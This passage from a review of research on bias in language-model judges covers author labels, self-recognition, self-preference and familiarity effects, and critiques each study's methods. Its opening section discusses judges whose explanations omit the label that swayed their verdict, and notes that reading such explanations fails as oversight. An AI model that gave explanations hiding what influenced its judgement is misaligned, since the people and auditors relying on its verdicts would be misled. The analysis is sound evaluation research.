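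This shows that Gemma could mention the professor, but not that it usually did. If each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 0.89. A student who receives one explanation with a grade would still have an 87% chance of not being told about the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence an answer partly through an explanation that doesn't mention the hint. That can't have happened in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment, because the judge gave its choice before its explanation. But the judge may have had innocent reasons for leaving out the label. The prompt included instructions to consider correctness and clarity and to give a brief reason, so explaining the choice in those terms followed the instructions. The label may also have changed how the judge read the answer. If an answer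 seemed clearer because an expert supposedly wrote it, the judge could accurately give clarity as its reason without mentioning why the answer seemed clearer.

To conceal the label's influence, the model would have to register that influence and then leave it out of its explanation. The experiment didn't test for this, although titles such as *The Judge Who Never Admits* suggest it. A first test could ask the judge to list everything that affected its choice, including any information about the authors. If it then mentioned the label more often in the pairs that flipped, but still rarely in the stable pairs, the original omissions were probably due to brevity. The comparison is essential because the new prompt might draw attention to the label and lead the judge to mention it everywhere. The form of the task probably matters too, since LLM reviews of research papers do sometimes mention an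 author's university.

Arcuschin and colleagues point out that reading a judge's explanations fails as oversight whether or not the omission is deliberate. An auditor therefore has to swap the labels and count how often the verdict changes.

### Whether explanations change when the verdict does not

A label could also alter an explanation without altering the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) looked for this effect in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, using five open models with seven to nine billion parameters as judges. The models compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most tests, both summaries in a pair were paraphrases by the same language model. The labels attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to a traditional program that copies sentences from the source. The study also included blind and placebo conditions.

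The verdicts are difficult to interpret as a response to what the labels said:

| Judge | Blind | Summary 1 labelled LLM | Labels exchanged | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The numbers show how often each judge chose summary 1. No judge moved to summary 2 when the labels were exchanged, as it should have if it was following the LLM label, although the first two columns alone look like overwhelming deference to that label. Most of these judges chose summary 1 more often with any pair of labels than with none. Tapwal and colleagues randomised the order of the summaries, so position bias shouldn't explain this. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

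Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed substantially even when the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and measured the distance between the labelled and blind versions as

*distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2*

where 0 means identical direction and 1 means opposite. The reported distances are around 0.75 to 0.81, which correspond to similarities between −0.5 and −0.62. That is an implausible result for two explanations of the same verdict about the same summaries, which should resemble each other closely. The figures may be on a different scale from the formula.

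A second measure was the share of explanations that were closer to a description of the side the label favoured than to a description of the other side. Mistral had the highest score, about 0.43, and three of the judges scored between 0 and 0.10, so even Mistral's explanations leaned towards the label less than half the time. The explanations of literary choices in Haverals and Martin's study are better evidence on this question. Judges there seldom reversed an argument unless their choice had also changed.

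The experiment gives better evidence about the order of explanation and verdict. In one version of the prompt, the judge first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with supporting quotations. It then scored the summaries from those notes alone and gave its verdict last. Judges using this prompt declared 82% to 94% of the pairs ties, with or without labels, and split their other choices about evenly between the two summaries. A tie was mostly the right answer, since two human annotators called 94 and 92 of 100 sampled pairs ties. Another prompt named the same four criteria but still asked for the verdict before the explanation, and it worked much less well. With true labels, judges using that prompt still chose summary 1 in 66% to 92% of cases. The summaries in each pair were nearly equal, so a judge could easily ignore the labels by declaring a tie. Writing notes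 first might reduce the label's influence less when one summary is slightly better and the label favours the other.

### Expectations about quality

Expert and educated labels probably work partly by raising the judge's expectations. In work separate from the health experiment, Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026, *From Expectation to Evaluation*) ran two experiments with a total sample of 1,260. They used introductory statements to raise or lower expectations of a suggestion before people and LLMs scored it. Both gave higher scores to suggestions of equal quality when expectations were higher, and the distortion grew with the gap between expected and actual quality.

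That second finding matters for label swaps because random labels create many such mismatches. An experimenter who puts the expert label on each answer in turn puts it on the weaker answer half the time. A real expert's answer would usually be good enough to fit the label, so the mismatch, and perhaps the distortion, would be smaller. Marioriyad and colleagues could examine this by sorting their ELI5 pairs by how clearly judges preferred one answer without labels.

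Sun and colleagues also report that people tended to adjust their scores unconsciously, while the LLMs changed theirs in "a consistent and traceable manner". This need not conflict with acknowledgement rates near zero, because a score can change predictably in response to a cue even if the judge's explanation never mentions it.

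## Summaries a model may recognise as its own

The labels in the experiments so far named a text's supposed author. A judge that recognises its own writing could favour it even without a label. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models do this. Later work confirms that judges often favour unlabelled text by models, including their own, but most of that preference now seems to have causes other than self-recognition.

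### Recognition and preference in news summaries

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 news articles each from XSUM, which pairs every article with a one-sentence human summary, and CNN/DailyMail, which pairs every article with a few short human-written highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised the same articles in the same formats. The researchers then showed each model its own summary beside one by a person or another model. They used one prompt to ask which summary it preferred and a separate prompt to ask which it had written. Each preference or recognition score is the average probability that the model gave to its own summary over both orders of the pair, so 0.5 is chance.

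GPT-4 scored 0.67 for recognition and 0.71 for preference on XSUM, and 0.75 and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. The other two models recognised their own summaries at about chance, and their preference scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.58. Recognition was harder with only one summary per prompt. In that setting, only GPT-4 showed any real ability to tell its own summaries from the rest, and it almost always answered that it had not written the summary, even when it had.

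To test whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 extra training to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. On XSUM, this raised GPT-3.5's recognition score from 0.54 to 0.90 and its preference score from 0.58 to 0.90. On CNN/DailyMail, which the training had not covered, recognition rose from 0.48 to 0.74 and preference from 0.43 to 0.75. Across the trained models, the relationship between the two scores was close to linear.

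The control models make this less convincing. Panickssery and colleagues also trained copies to pick the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These copies' scores fell on the same line, which the researchers treat as evidence against a side effect of training. But the GPT-3.5 copy trained to compare vowels in CNN/DailyMail summaries scored 0.18 for recognition and 0.17 for preference on that dataset. It had apparently started to pick the summary with more vowels whichever question it received. Every prompt required the answer "1" or "2", so training on one question may have changed the answers to the others. Recognition training could have raised preference scores in the same way.

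In a better test, reported in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to recognise their own answers, then had them rank many models' answers to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. This training could make a model rank its own answers higher there too, although the format was quite different.

Without such training, much of the influence seems to run from preference to recognition instead. St. Amand and colleagues tested up to 21 models and found that they tended to claim as their own whichever answer they thought better, so recognition fell below chance against much stronger rivals. In pairwise tests, how often a model preferred its own answers accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it recognised them, depending on the kind of text. Some recognition probably remains after allowing for quality, since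 17 of 23 model set-ups were still clearly above chance against rivals of equal strength in the main pairwise test.

### Exchanging the names on two summaries

Panickssery and colleagues also repeated the preference test with a model's name after each summary, first with the correct names and then with the names swapped. The table gives the score for the summary that the judge actually wrote.

| Judge | Articles | No names | True names | Names exchanged |
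|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 7B | XSUM | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 7B | CNN/DailyMail | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, GPT-4 gave about 70% of the probability to whichever summary had its name, so the name had more effect than anything it recognised in the text. On CNN/DailyMail, it still preferred its own summary when that summary had the other name. Its preference without labels was much stronger on that dataset, and labels generally have less effect when a judge already has a strong preference.

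Llama 2's results are hard to interpret. Adding names raised its preference for its own summaries from chance to at least 0.82, but swapping the names made no difference. If the model had been responding to what the names meant, its preference should have reversed.

In the XSUM reversal, GPT-4 favoured text labelled with GPT-4's name. Panickssery and colleagues present this as evidence that recognition causes preference, but the prompt did not tell the judge that it was GPT-4, and a judge might favour that name because GPT-4 had a better reputation than Llama 2.

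### Familiar text

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it if it likes any text that it finds predictable. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of *n* tokens,

*perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token))*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If a model gave the four tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8. If the two less likely tokens had a probability of only 0.05, it would be 6.3. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by choosing tokens it considered likely.

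If a judge favours its own text because it recognises it, it should prefer that text to another with the same perplexity, whereas a judge that responds only to familiarity should treat the two alike. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of chatbot answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with human votes. Most judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four of the six did so more strongly than people did. When perplexity was equal, those four chose answers at similar rates whether or not they had written them.

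GPT-4 showed the largest self-preference of the judges, but Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain its perplexities. It agreed with 94.5% of the human votes for its own answers and only 42.5% of the votes against them, which gives a bias score of 0.52. The quality of GPT-4's answers probably accounts for part of that score. People had preferred its answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so its answers were probably good in many of the pairs it lost. A neutral judge might have disagreed with a fair number of those votes too.

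Familiarity can also explain why judges favour related models. In a reanalysis published in October 2026, Żatuchin reviews this research and reports that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favoured answers from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The judges in that experiment never scored their own answers, so they could not have been recognising their own work.

Recognition and familiarity may be partly the same process. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read answers to 20 prompts written by all five. Each model was more certain what came next when it read its own answers, as measured by the lower entropy of its predictions. The effect was absent in the smallest models and grew with size. Part of it came from an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. But models used a different mechanism when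 they explicitly reported whether a text was their own. A judge could therefore process its own text differently and still fail a recognition test. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not ask the models to grade anything, so it is still a guess that this signal leads to higher scores.

### Better text

A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics, general knowledge and programming, where they could check which answers were correct. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer in mathematics pairs with exactly one correct answer, it was right 96.6% of the time.

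The same judge also chose its own answer in 86% of the mathematics cases where that answer was wrong and the rival's was right. Both figures can be high because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in which exactly one answer is correct, and its own is correct in 95. If it chooses its own answer in 94 of those and in four of the other five, it is right in 94 of the 98 cases where it chooses itself (96%), but it still chooses itself in 80% of the cases where its answer is wrong. An average over all 100 pairs would make this judge look very reliable, but it would be much less reliable for a student whose correct answer contradicts the judge's mistake.

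*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of three other models as a standard, because open-ended answers have no answer key. Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of comparisons, but this does not by itself show self-preference, because the three outside judges preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%. The majority verdict agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 test pairs. Rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference, so some of it probably depends on style.

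### Judges that cannot tell which answer is better

Even when a judge votes for its own wrong answer, authorship may not be the reason. A model that gets a question wrong is often a poor judge of other answers to it, and if it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer about half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated guessing from self-preference by replacing the judge's answer with another model's.

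They started with questions where the judge's answer was worse than a rival's. They measured the probability that the judge voted for its own answer, then replaced that answer with one by a third model that was also worse than the rival's. The measure of self-preference is

*excess = P(vote for own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)*

If a judge gives its own wrong answers 40% of the vote and other models' wrong answers 36%, only four points depend on authorship. These are some of the results:

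| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Open-ended requests | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-ended requests | 39.1% | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty. In a simple average of their results without the news summaries, judges gave 39% of the vote to their own worse answers and 34% to other models' worse answers.

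The high percentage reflects the earlier measures as much as the judges. Chen, Wang and colleagues had given Qwen2.5 0.5B a self-preference score of 41.7 points, one of their highest. In the first row of the table, the same model chooses almost at random, regardless of who wrote the worse answer. It appeared to favour its own writing because its answers were usually worse and it could not tell better answers from worse ones.

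The average was five points, but on general knowledge two of the strongest judges still favoured their own wrong answers by around 20 points. This may be because a judge works out its answer again while grading and repeats its mistake. But Roytburg and colleagues got similar, though noisier, results when they used only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge, so agreement with the answer is unlikely to explain all of the excess.

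The replacement test shows that authorship often makes little difference, but it does not show that uncertainty is the reason. A judge that firmly believes a wrong answer will also vote for that answer regardless of who wrote it. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges were less likely to favour their own wrong answers when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues, using the replacement control, found no consistent benefit from written reasoning, and the Qwen models' self-preference seemed to increase.

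The XSUM row also casts doubt on Panickssery and colleagues' original finding, since GPT-4 gave its own worse summaries less support than other models' worse summaries. This result comes from only 104 examples, with GPT-5 judging which summaries were worse. The replacements came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, so they may have been better than GPT-4's losing summaries. The test gives good reason to doubt that GPT-4 favoured its own summaries because they were its own, but is too weak to show that it was biased against them.

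### A shared taste for model-written text

Judges may also favour text by models in general. In a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. The same five models had written the AI descriptions. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of cases, while people chose them in 36%.

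In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data to test whether models favoured their own descriptions more than those by other models. Five models each judged descriptions written by all five. For products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time on average, and chose other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. The difference between these averages, the own-model premium, was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films.

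The combined premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin tested it by reassigning which judge counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these gave a premium at least as large, so *p* is 0.14. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point premium but could easily have missed a premium of two or three points. The data cover only five models, all from 2024 or earlier, and no judge had to choose between two models' descriptions. Żatuchin discloses a competing interest, since he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

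An LLM judge showed a similar preference when scoring short stories. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models. Human readers and the LLM judge scored them on 11 qualities without being told who wrote them. The human readers' scores differed significantly on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and both favoured the AI stories. The LLM judge favoured the AI stories on all 11.

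The judge's scores were so high that the size of this bias is hard to assess. It gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90, a gap about the same as the 0.11 points among people. The novelty scores are more informative, with a gap of 0.70 points for the judge and 0.15 for people. Tutone and colleagues call the result self-preference, but the stories came from five different models, so a shared taste fits the result better. The judge also tended to give higher scores to stories with lower perplexity, as the familiarity account predicts.

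### Corrections to a model's own draft

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether a model defends its own writing against correction. Four mid-range models wrote drafts to instructions that a program could check, such as writing entirely in capitals. The experimenters kept 85 drafts that broke an instruction and, for each, found an edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, with the draft still visible as its previous reply. A model from another company made the same decision in a new conversation. The test therefore doesn't depend on subjective judgements of quality or on the model recognising its own style.

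The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the correct fixes, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to 2.7, so there is no sign that authors were more likely to reject fixes to their own drafts. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because rejection rates were between 14% and 18% for all four authors but ranged from 9% to 44% for their comparison models. A strict comparison model could hide an author's tendency to reject fixes to its own draft. Having all three other models judge every draft would largely solve this.

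When author models did reject a fix, they claimed in 38 of 39 explanations that it was inadequate or caused another problem, and expressed a preference for the original in only one. This is weak evidence about their motives, because judges' explanations often omit what influenced them. The result also covers only simple corrections, and a model might still resist changes to its style or argument, where it has more room to disagree.

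### Blind preferences and label effects

A judge's preference for unlabelled AI text does not predict how it will react to an AI label. The judges in Sun and colleagues' health experiment favoured AI text but penalised the AI label. With such a judge, removing the labels can widen the gap between AI and human essays. For example, if a judge gives AI essays an extra 0.5 points for their style and deducts 0.4 points for an AI label, AI essays lead by 0.1 points when correctly labelled and by 0.5 points when unlabelled.

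Recognition could also interfere with a label swap, because a judge that recognises its own text might discount a false label. GPT-4's XSUM results suggest that this was not a serious problem in 2024, since the labels affected its judgements more than any recognition did. It may matter more with newer models, because stronger models tend to recognise their own text better. An experimenter can check by asking the judge, in a separate call, which of the unlabelled texts it wrote. If the label effect is smaller for texts that the judge identifies correctly, a plausible reason is that it discounted the false labels.

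A judge with no blind self-preference may still favour text it believes is its own. The replacement test and the grid of five models both used unlabelled text, which the judge may not have recognised as its own. Testing this requires telling the judge, truthfully or not, that it wrote the text.

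## Texts labelled as the judge's own or with a model's name

A prompt can attribute a text to the judge by calling it "your own" or by giving the judge's name. A name also carries a reputation, so if Claude favours text labelled "Claude", it may be favouring its own work, or it may have learned from its training text that Claude writes well. In the second case, other judges should favour the label too. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, kept names out of the prompt and found that all ten judges gave the same material higher scores when the prompt called it the judge's own. Experiments with named models mostly show the effect of reputation, although telling a model that it is a different model can change which name it favours.

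### Story ideas without a writing style

A judge that recognises its own prose may reject a false label. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. The pool held 200 one-sentence requirements for a story, each describing an event, character, setting or style. Ten models, most of them from April 2026, each picked the 20 sentences they considered most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, producing 300 sets in total. Nobody wrote stories from these sets, so they show a model's choices but none of its phrasing.

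The choices still differed between models. A simple classifier, which compared each set with the five most similar ones, identified the model that had chosen it 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. Each judge's own sets therefore had distinctive features that the judge could have favoured.

In the blind experiment, the ten models scored every set three times, from 1 to 7, on originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling) and "dimensionality" (whether the elements depend on one another). Seven of the ten gave higher average scores to their own sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, averaging 4.88 for its own sets and 3.79 for the others. Qwen3.6-35B had the largest gap in the other direction, averaging 3.75 for its own sets and 4.65 for the others.

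These gaps mix self-preference with quality. Nearly every judge gave Kimi's sets high scores, so Kimi may have been right to do so. To remove differences in quality and in the judges' severity, Chae and colleagues fitted this regression:

*score = β₀ + β_S · self + judge + chooser + set*

Here *self* is 1 if the judge chose the set and 0 if another model did. The *judge* term accounts for some judges scoring more generously than others, the *chooser* term for some models choosing better sets, and the *set* term for each set being scored more than once. The coefficient *β_S* is the number of extra points judges give their own sets after these adjustments.

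Across all ten judges, *β_S* was 0.18. When Chae and colleagues left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it fell to 0.003 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). Those two models had barely distinguished between sets, putting at least 81% of their scores on two adjacent values for every criterion.

Both affected the estimate even though they had scored their own sets about the same as everyone else's, because a judge that gives everything a 6 can still appear biased in this regression. Suppose the other judges put Mistral's sets one point below average. The regression then predicts that Mistral will also score its own sets one point lower. If Mistral gives them its usual 6, the regression counts the one-point difference as self-preference.

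Leaving out such judges is reasonable, but the resulting average hides large differences between judges. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the self-preference effect vary between them, the estimate remained 0.18, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.44, and the standard deviation between judges was 0.41 points. The ten models therefore had no clear shared tendency to favour their own sets, though some may have favoured or marked down their own by several tenths of a point. The finding doesn't carry over to ordinary prose, where a judge may prefer a familiar style.

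### The same sets under two labels

For the labelled experiment, Chae and colleagues built 40 pairs of sets for each judge. Each pair had one set chosen by the judge and one chosen by another model. The judge's blind scores for the two had to be within 0.25 points of each other on average and within one point on each criterion. Each judge then scored every set separately, three times under each of two labels, for 4,800 evaluations in total. The first sentence of the prompt called the set either "your own selection" or the selection of "another language model".

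| Who really chose the set | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changes the score by more than 0.4 points in each row, while the real source changes it by 0.02 at most in each column. The regression for this experiment estimates both effects together:

*score = β₀ + β_L · label + β_A · actual + β_LA · (label × actual) + judge + set*

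The variable *label* is 1 if the prompt calls the set the judge's own, and *actual* is 1 if the judge really chose it. The predicted score starts from a baseline for another model's set with a true label. It then adds *β_L* for a self label, *β_A* for real authorship and *β_LA* when both apply, with adjustments for the judge and the set. The estimates were *β_L* = 0.43, *β_A* = 0.02 and *β_LA* = −0.01, and only *β_L* was statistically significant. They reproduce the table. From the baseline of 4.48, a false self label gives 4.48 + 0.43 = 4.91, and a true one gives 4.48 + 0.43 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 4.92.

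Chae and colleagues had chosen pairs that each judge had already scored about equally, so the near-zero effect of the real source mainly confirms that the matching worked and is not further evidence that self-preference is absent. The interaction, *β_LA*, is more informative. If the judges had recognised their own sets and discounted false labels, the label would have affected the two kinds of set differently, but it raised the scores of both by practically the same amount.

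The self label raised scores by 0.57 points for dimensionality and 0.53 for originality, compared with 0.32 for tellability and 0.29 for coherence. Coherence is probably the easiest of the four to check, because a judge can look for requirements that contradict each other. The larger effects on originality and dimensionality fit the pattern that labels matter more for qualities that are harder to judge from the text alone.

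### Rewards and penalties by judge

Chae and colleagues also compared each judge's labelled scores with its blind scores for the same sets. The table shows the average change in points, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13* | −0.52* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30* | −0.34* |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18* | −0.44* |
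| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15* | −0.39* |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08* | −0.27* |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13* | −0.20* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44* | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28* | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19* | −0.38* |

Six judges raised their scores under the self label and lowered them under the other label. DeepSeek and Claude only raised scores under the self label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the other label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but by less when the prompt called the set its own. The gap between the two labels ranged from 0.19 points for Llama to 0.65 for Qwen3.6-35B.

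The regression assumes that the label has the same effect on every judge, so its *p*-value is weak evidence about how other models would behave. The agreement between judges is better evidence. If each judge were equally likely to favour either label, the chance that all ten would favour the same one would be 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2%. Two of the models belong to the Qwen family, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

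Averaged over the ten judges, the self label added 0.15 points and the other label subtracted 0.28, so about two-thirds of the effect was a penalty for another model's work. Some of this may be the familiar penalty for AI labels, because "another language model" makes explicit that an AI made the selection and "your own selection" does not. A third label, such as "another person's selection", would have shown whether the judges were marking down any other author or AI authors in particular.

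The blind scores are also an imperfect baseline, because only the labelled prompts mentioned, in their opening sentence, that the author had picked these sentences as the most useful ones for a story. That information could explain why Llama lowered its scores under both labels, but not the gap between the labels, because it appeared with both.

### Research proposals

To see whether the effect extends to full texts, Chae and colleagues had the ten models write 90 research proposals, nine each. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, then rewrote them all in the same style. The ten judges scored the proposals blind from 1 to 10 using a standard review form. Chae and colleagues then formed 85 pairs of proposals whose overall scores differed by at most half a point, and added the same two kinds of label.

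| Criterion | Effect of the self label, in points | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.196 | < 0.001 |
| Novelty | +0.244 | 0.003 |
| Excitement | +0.206 | < 0.001 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.047 | 0.202 |
| Feasibility | −0.116 | 0.016 |

The real source again made no significant difference. The label effect was much smaller than for the story sets. The overall shift was 0.196 on a 1–10 scale, about 2% of the range, compared with 0.43 on a 1–7 scale for the stories, about 7% of the range. Each judge rated eight or nine pairs, too few to tell which judges the label affected most.

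Chae and colleagues interpret the lower feasibility scores as a sign that a self label doesn't simply raise all of a judge's scores. Judges may associate novelty with difficulty, so a label that makes a proposal seem more novel could also make it seem less feasible. But the result may be due to chance. With five criteria, a common correction for multiple tests would require a *p*-value below 0.01, and the feasibility result does not meet that threshold.

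### Ratings and corrections of checkable answers

A higher rating does little harm if the judge still corrects the mistakes in the text. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) measured both ratings and corrections. They gave models proposed answers that the prompt attributed to the model itself, another assistant or an undisclosed source. In one task, the model rated the answer's reliability from 1 to 7. In another, it could keep or replace the answer. They compared only prompts that were identical apart from the line naming the source.

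Across 40 model versions run at temperature 0.7, the same answer scored 0.105 points higher (95% interval 0.058 to 0.157) when the prompt attributed it to the model itself than when the prompt attributed it to another assistant. At temperature zero, the difference was nearly the same, at 0.107. Compared with leaving the source undisclosed, labelling the answer as the model's own raised its score by 0.058 points, and labelling it as another assistant's lowered it by 0.047, though the second change could be zero.

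The effect is about a quarter of the size of the one for story sets, on a scale of the same length. The answers were easier to check than the story sets, which may explain part of the difference, but the models, wording and questions differed too. Some individual models also showed larger effects than the average. GPT-4o-mini's mean rating was 4.34 for answers labelled as its own and 3.93 for those labelled as another assistant's. Its mean was 4.30 when the source was undisclosed, so nearly all of the gap came from lower ratings for answers labelled as the other assistant's.

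In the matching correction task at temperature 0.7, 34 model versions replaced every wrong answer under both labels, across 1,073 responses under the self label and 1,036 under the other label. This test could hardly have detected an effect on decisions, so it is weak evidence that labels affect ratings but not decisions.

This result is limited by a ceiling effect, because the questions were so easy that the models scored 100% under both labels. Suppose a self label doubles the chance that a model leaves a mistake in place. If that chance is normally 1 in 10,000, doubling it adds about 0.1 failures per thousand responses, which nobody would notice. If harder questions raise the normal chance to 1 in 10, doubling it adds a hundred failures per thousand. The perfect scores are therefore compatible with a doubling, a halving or no effect. Satla and Nagaraj give no interval for this result.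 The usual method estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed differences, and these were all zero, so every resample would be zero too.

Their test on 60 public reasoning questions is more informative, because models made more mistakes on them. The questions involved tasks such as working out dates and tracking objects that people swap. Satla and Nagaraj supplied one correct and one wrong answer to each question and tested 41 model versions in three groups with different models and temperature settings. The table shows the result under the self label minus the result under the other label, with 95% intervals.

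| Model versions | Rating of wrong answers, in points | Wrong answers corrected, in percentage points | Correct answers kept, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 18 | +0.10 (0.04 to 0.18) | +0.11 (−1.25 to 1.45) | +1.46 (0.40 to 2.71) |
| 10 added, temperature zero | −0.05 (−0.26 to 0.14) | +1.48 (−0.99 to 4.25) | +2.15 (−0.27 to 5.40) |
| 13 added, default temperature | +0.04 (0.01 to 0.09) | +0.21 (−0.82 to 1.41) | +0.42 (−0.08 to 1.05) |

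If the self label made models defend their mistakes, the differences in the middle column would be negative. All three are slightly positive, and the intervals make a loss of more than about 1.3 percentage points unlikely in any group. These differences are much more informative than the perfect scores, although they cover only questions with a definite answer. In the original 18 versions, the self label slightly increased how often models kept correct answers.

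Naming any author may matter more than whether that author is the judge. Among the same 18 versions, models corrected 1.4 percentage points fewer wrong answers under the self label and 1.7 points fewer under the other label than when the source was undisclosed. The 13 versions at the default temperature showed no such drops. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that explicitly telling a model it had produced the item under review had little effect by itself.

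Labels can also change decisions in other settings, sometimes against the model's own answer. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer a question, then answer again after seeing their own first answer and one other copy's. The copies were identical, so when the two answers differed, neither should have had an advantage on average. With the answers labelled, Qwen2.5 32B adopted the other copy's answer more often than it kept its own, by 61 percentage points on a general-knowledge test. Without the labels, the difference was about 2 points.

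Most of the other models Choi and colleagues tested also leaned towards the copy labelled as someone else's. Debate encourages participants to reconsider their answers, which may make an answer with that label look like a correction. The effect of a self label therefore depends on the task, and the preference Chae and colleagues found when judges scored story sets does not hold for every task.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as labels

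Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) used real model names as labels in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a post of about 200 words for each of ten blog titles, 30 posts in all. The same three models then chose the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They did this without labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels, so that each model's posts appeared once under each of the other two models' names.

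Saraf and colleagues report that labels moved the share of "best" choices by up to 50 percentage points, and the ratings by up to 12. Informativeness ratings changed most and conciseness ratings hardly at all. They also write that in the first set of false labels, judges consistently favoured posts they believed to be their own, but this is inconsistent with their numbers. In the two examples they give, Gemini chose posts labelled "Claude" 51% of the time, and Claude chose posts labelled "ChatGPT" 54% of the time. Claude had written the posts labelled "ChatGPT", while those labelled with its own name were by Gemini.

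The clearest way to separate self-preference from reputation is to track how often each judge chooses the posts it actually wrote as the name on them changes. The table gives the percentage of titles for which the judge chose its own post. Random choice would give 33%. The paper's text does not give the two missing values.

| Judge and author | No label | Labelled "ChatGPT" | Labelled "Claude" | Labelled "Gemini" |
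|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0 | 44.7 | – | 25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 54.2 | 60.0 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3 | – | 51.4 | 11.3 |

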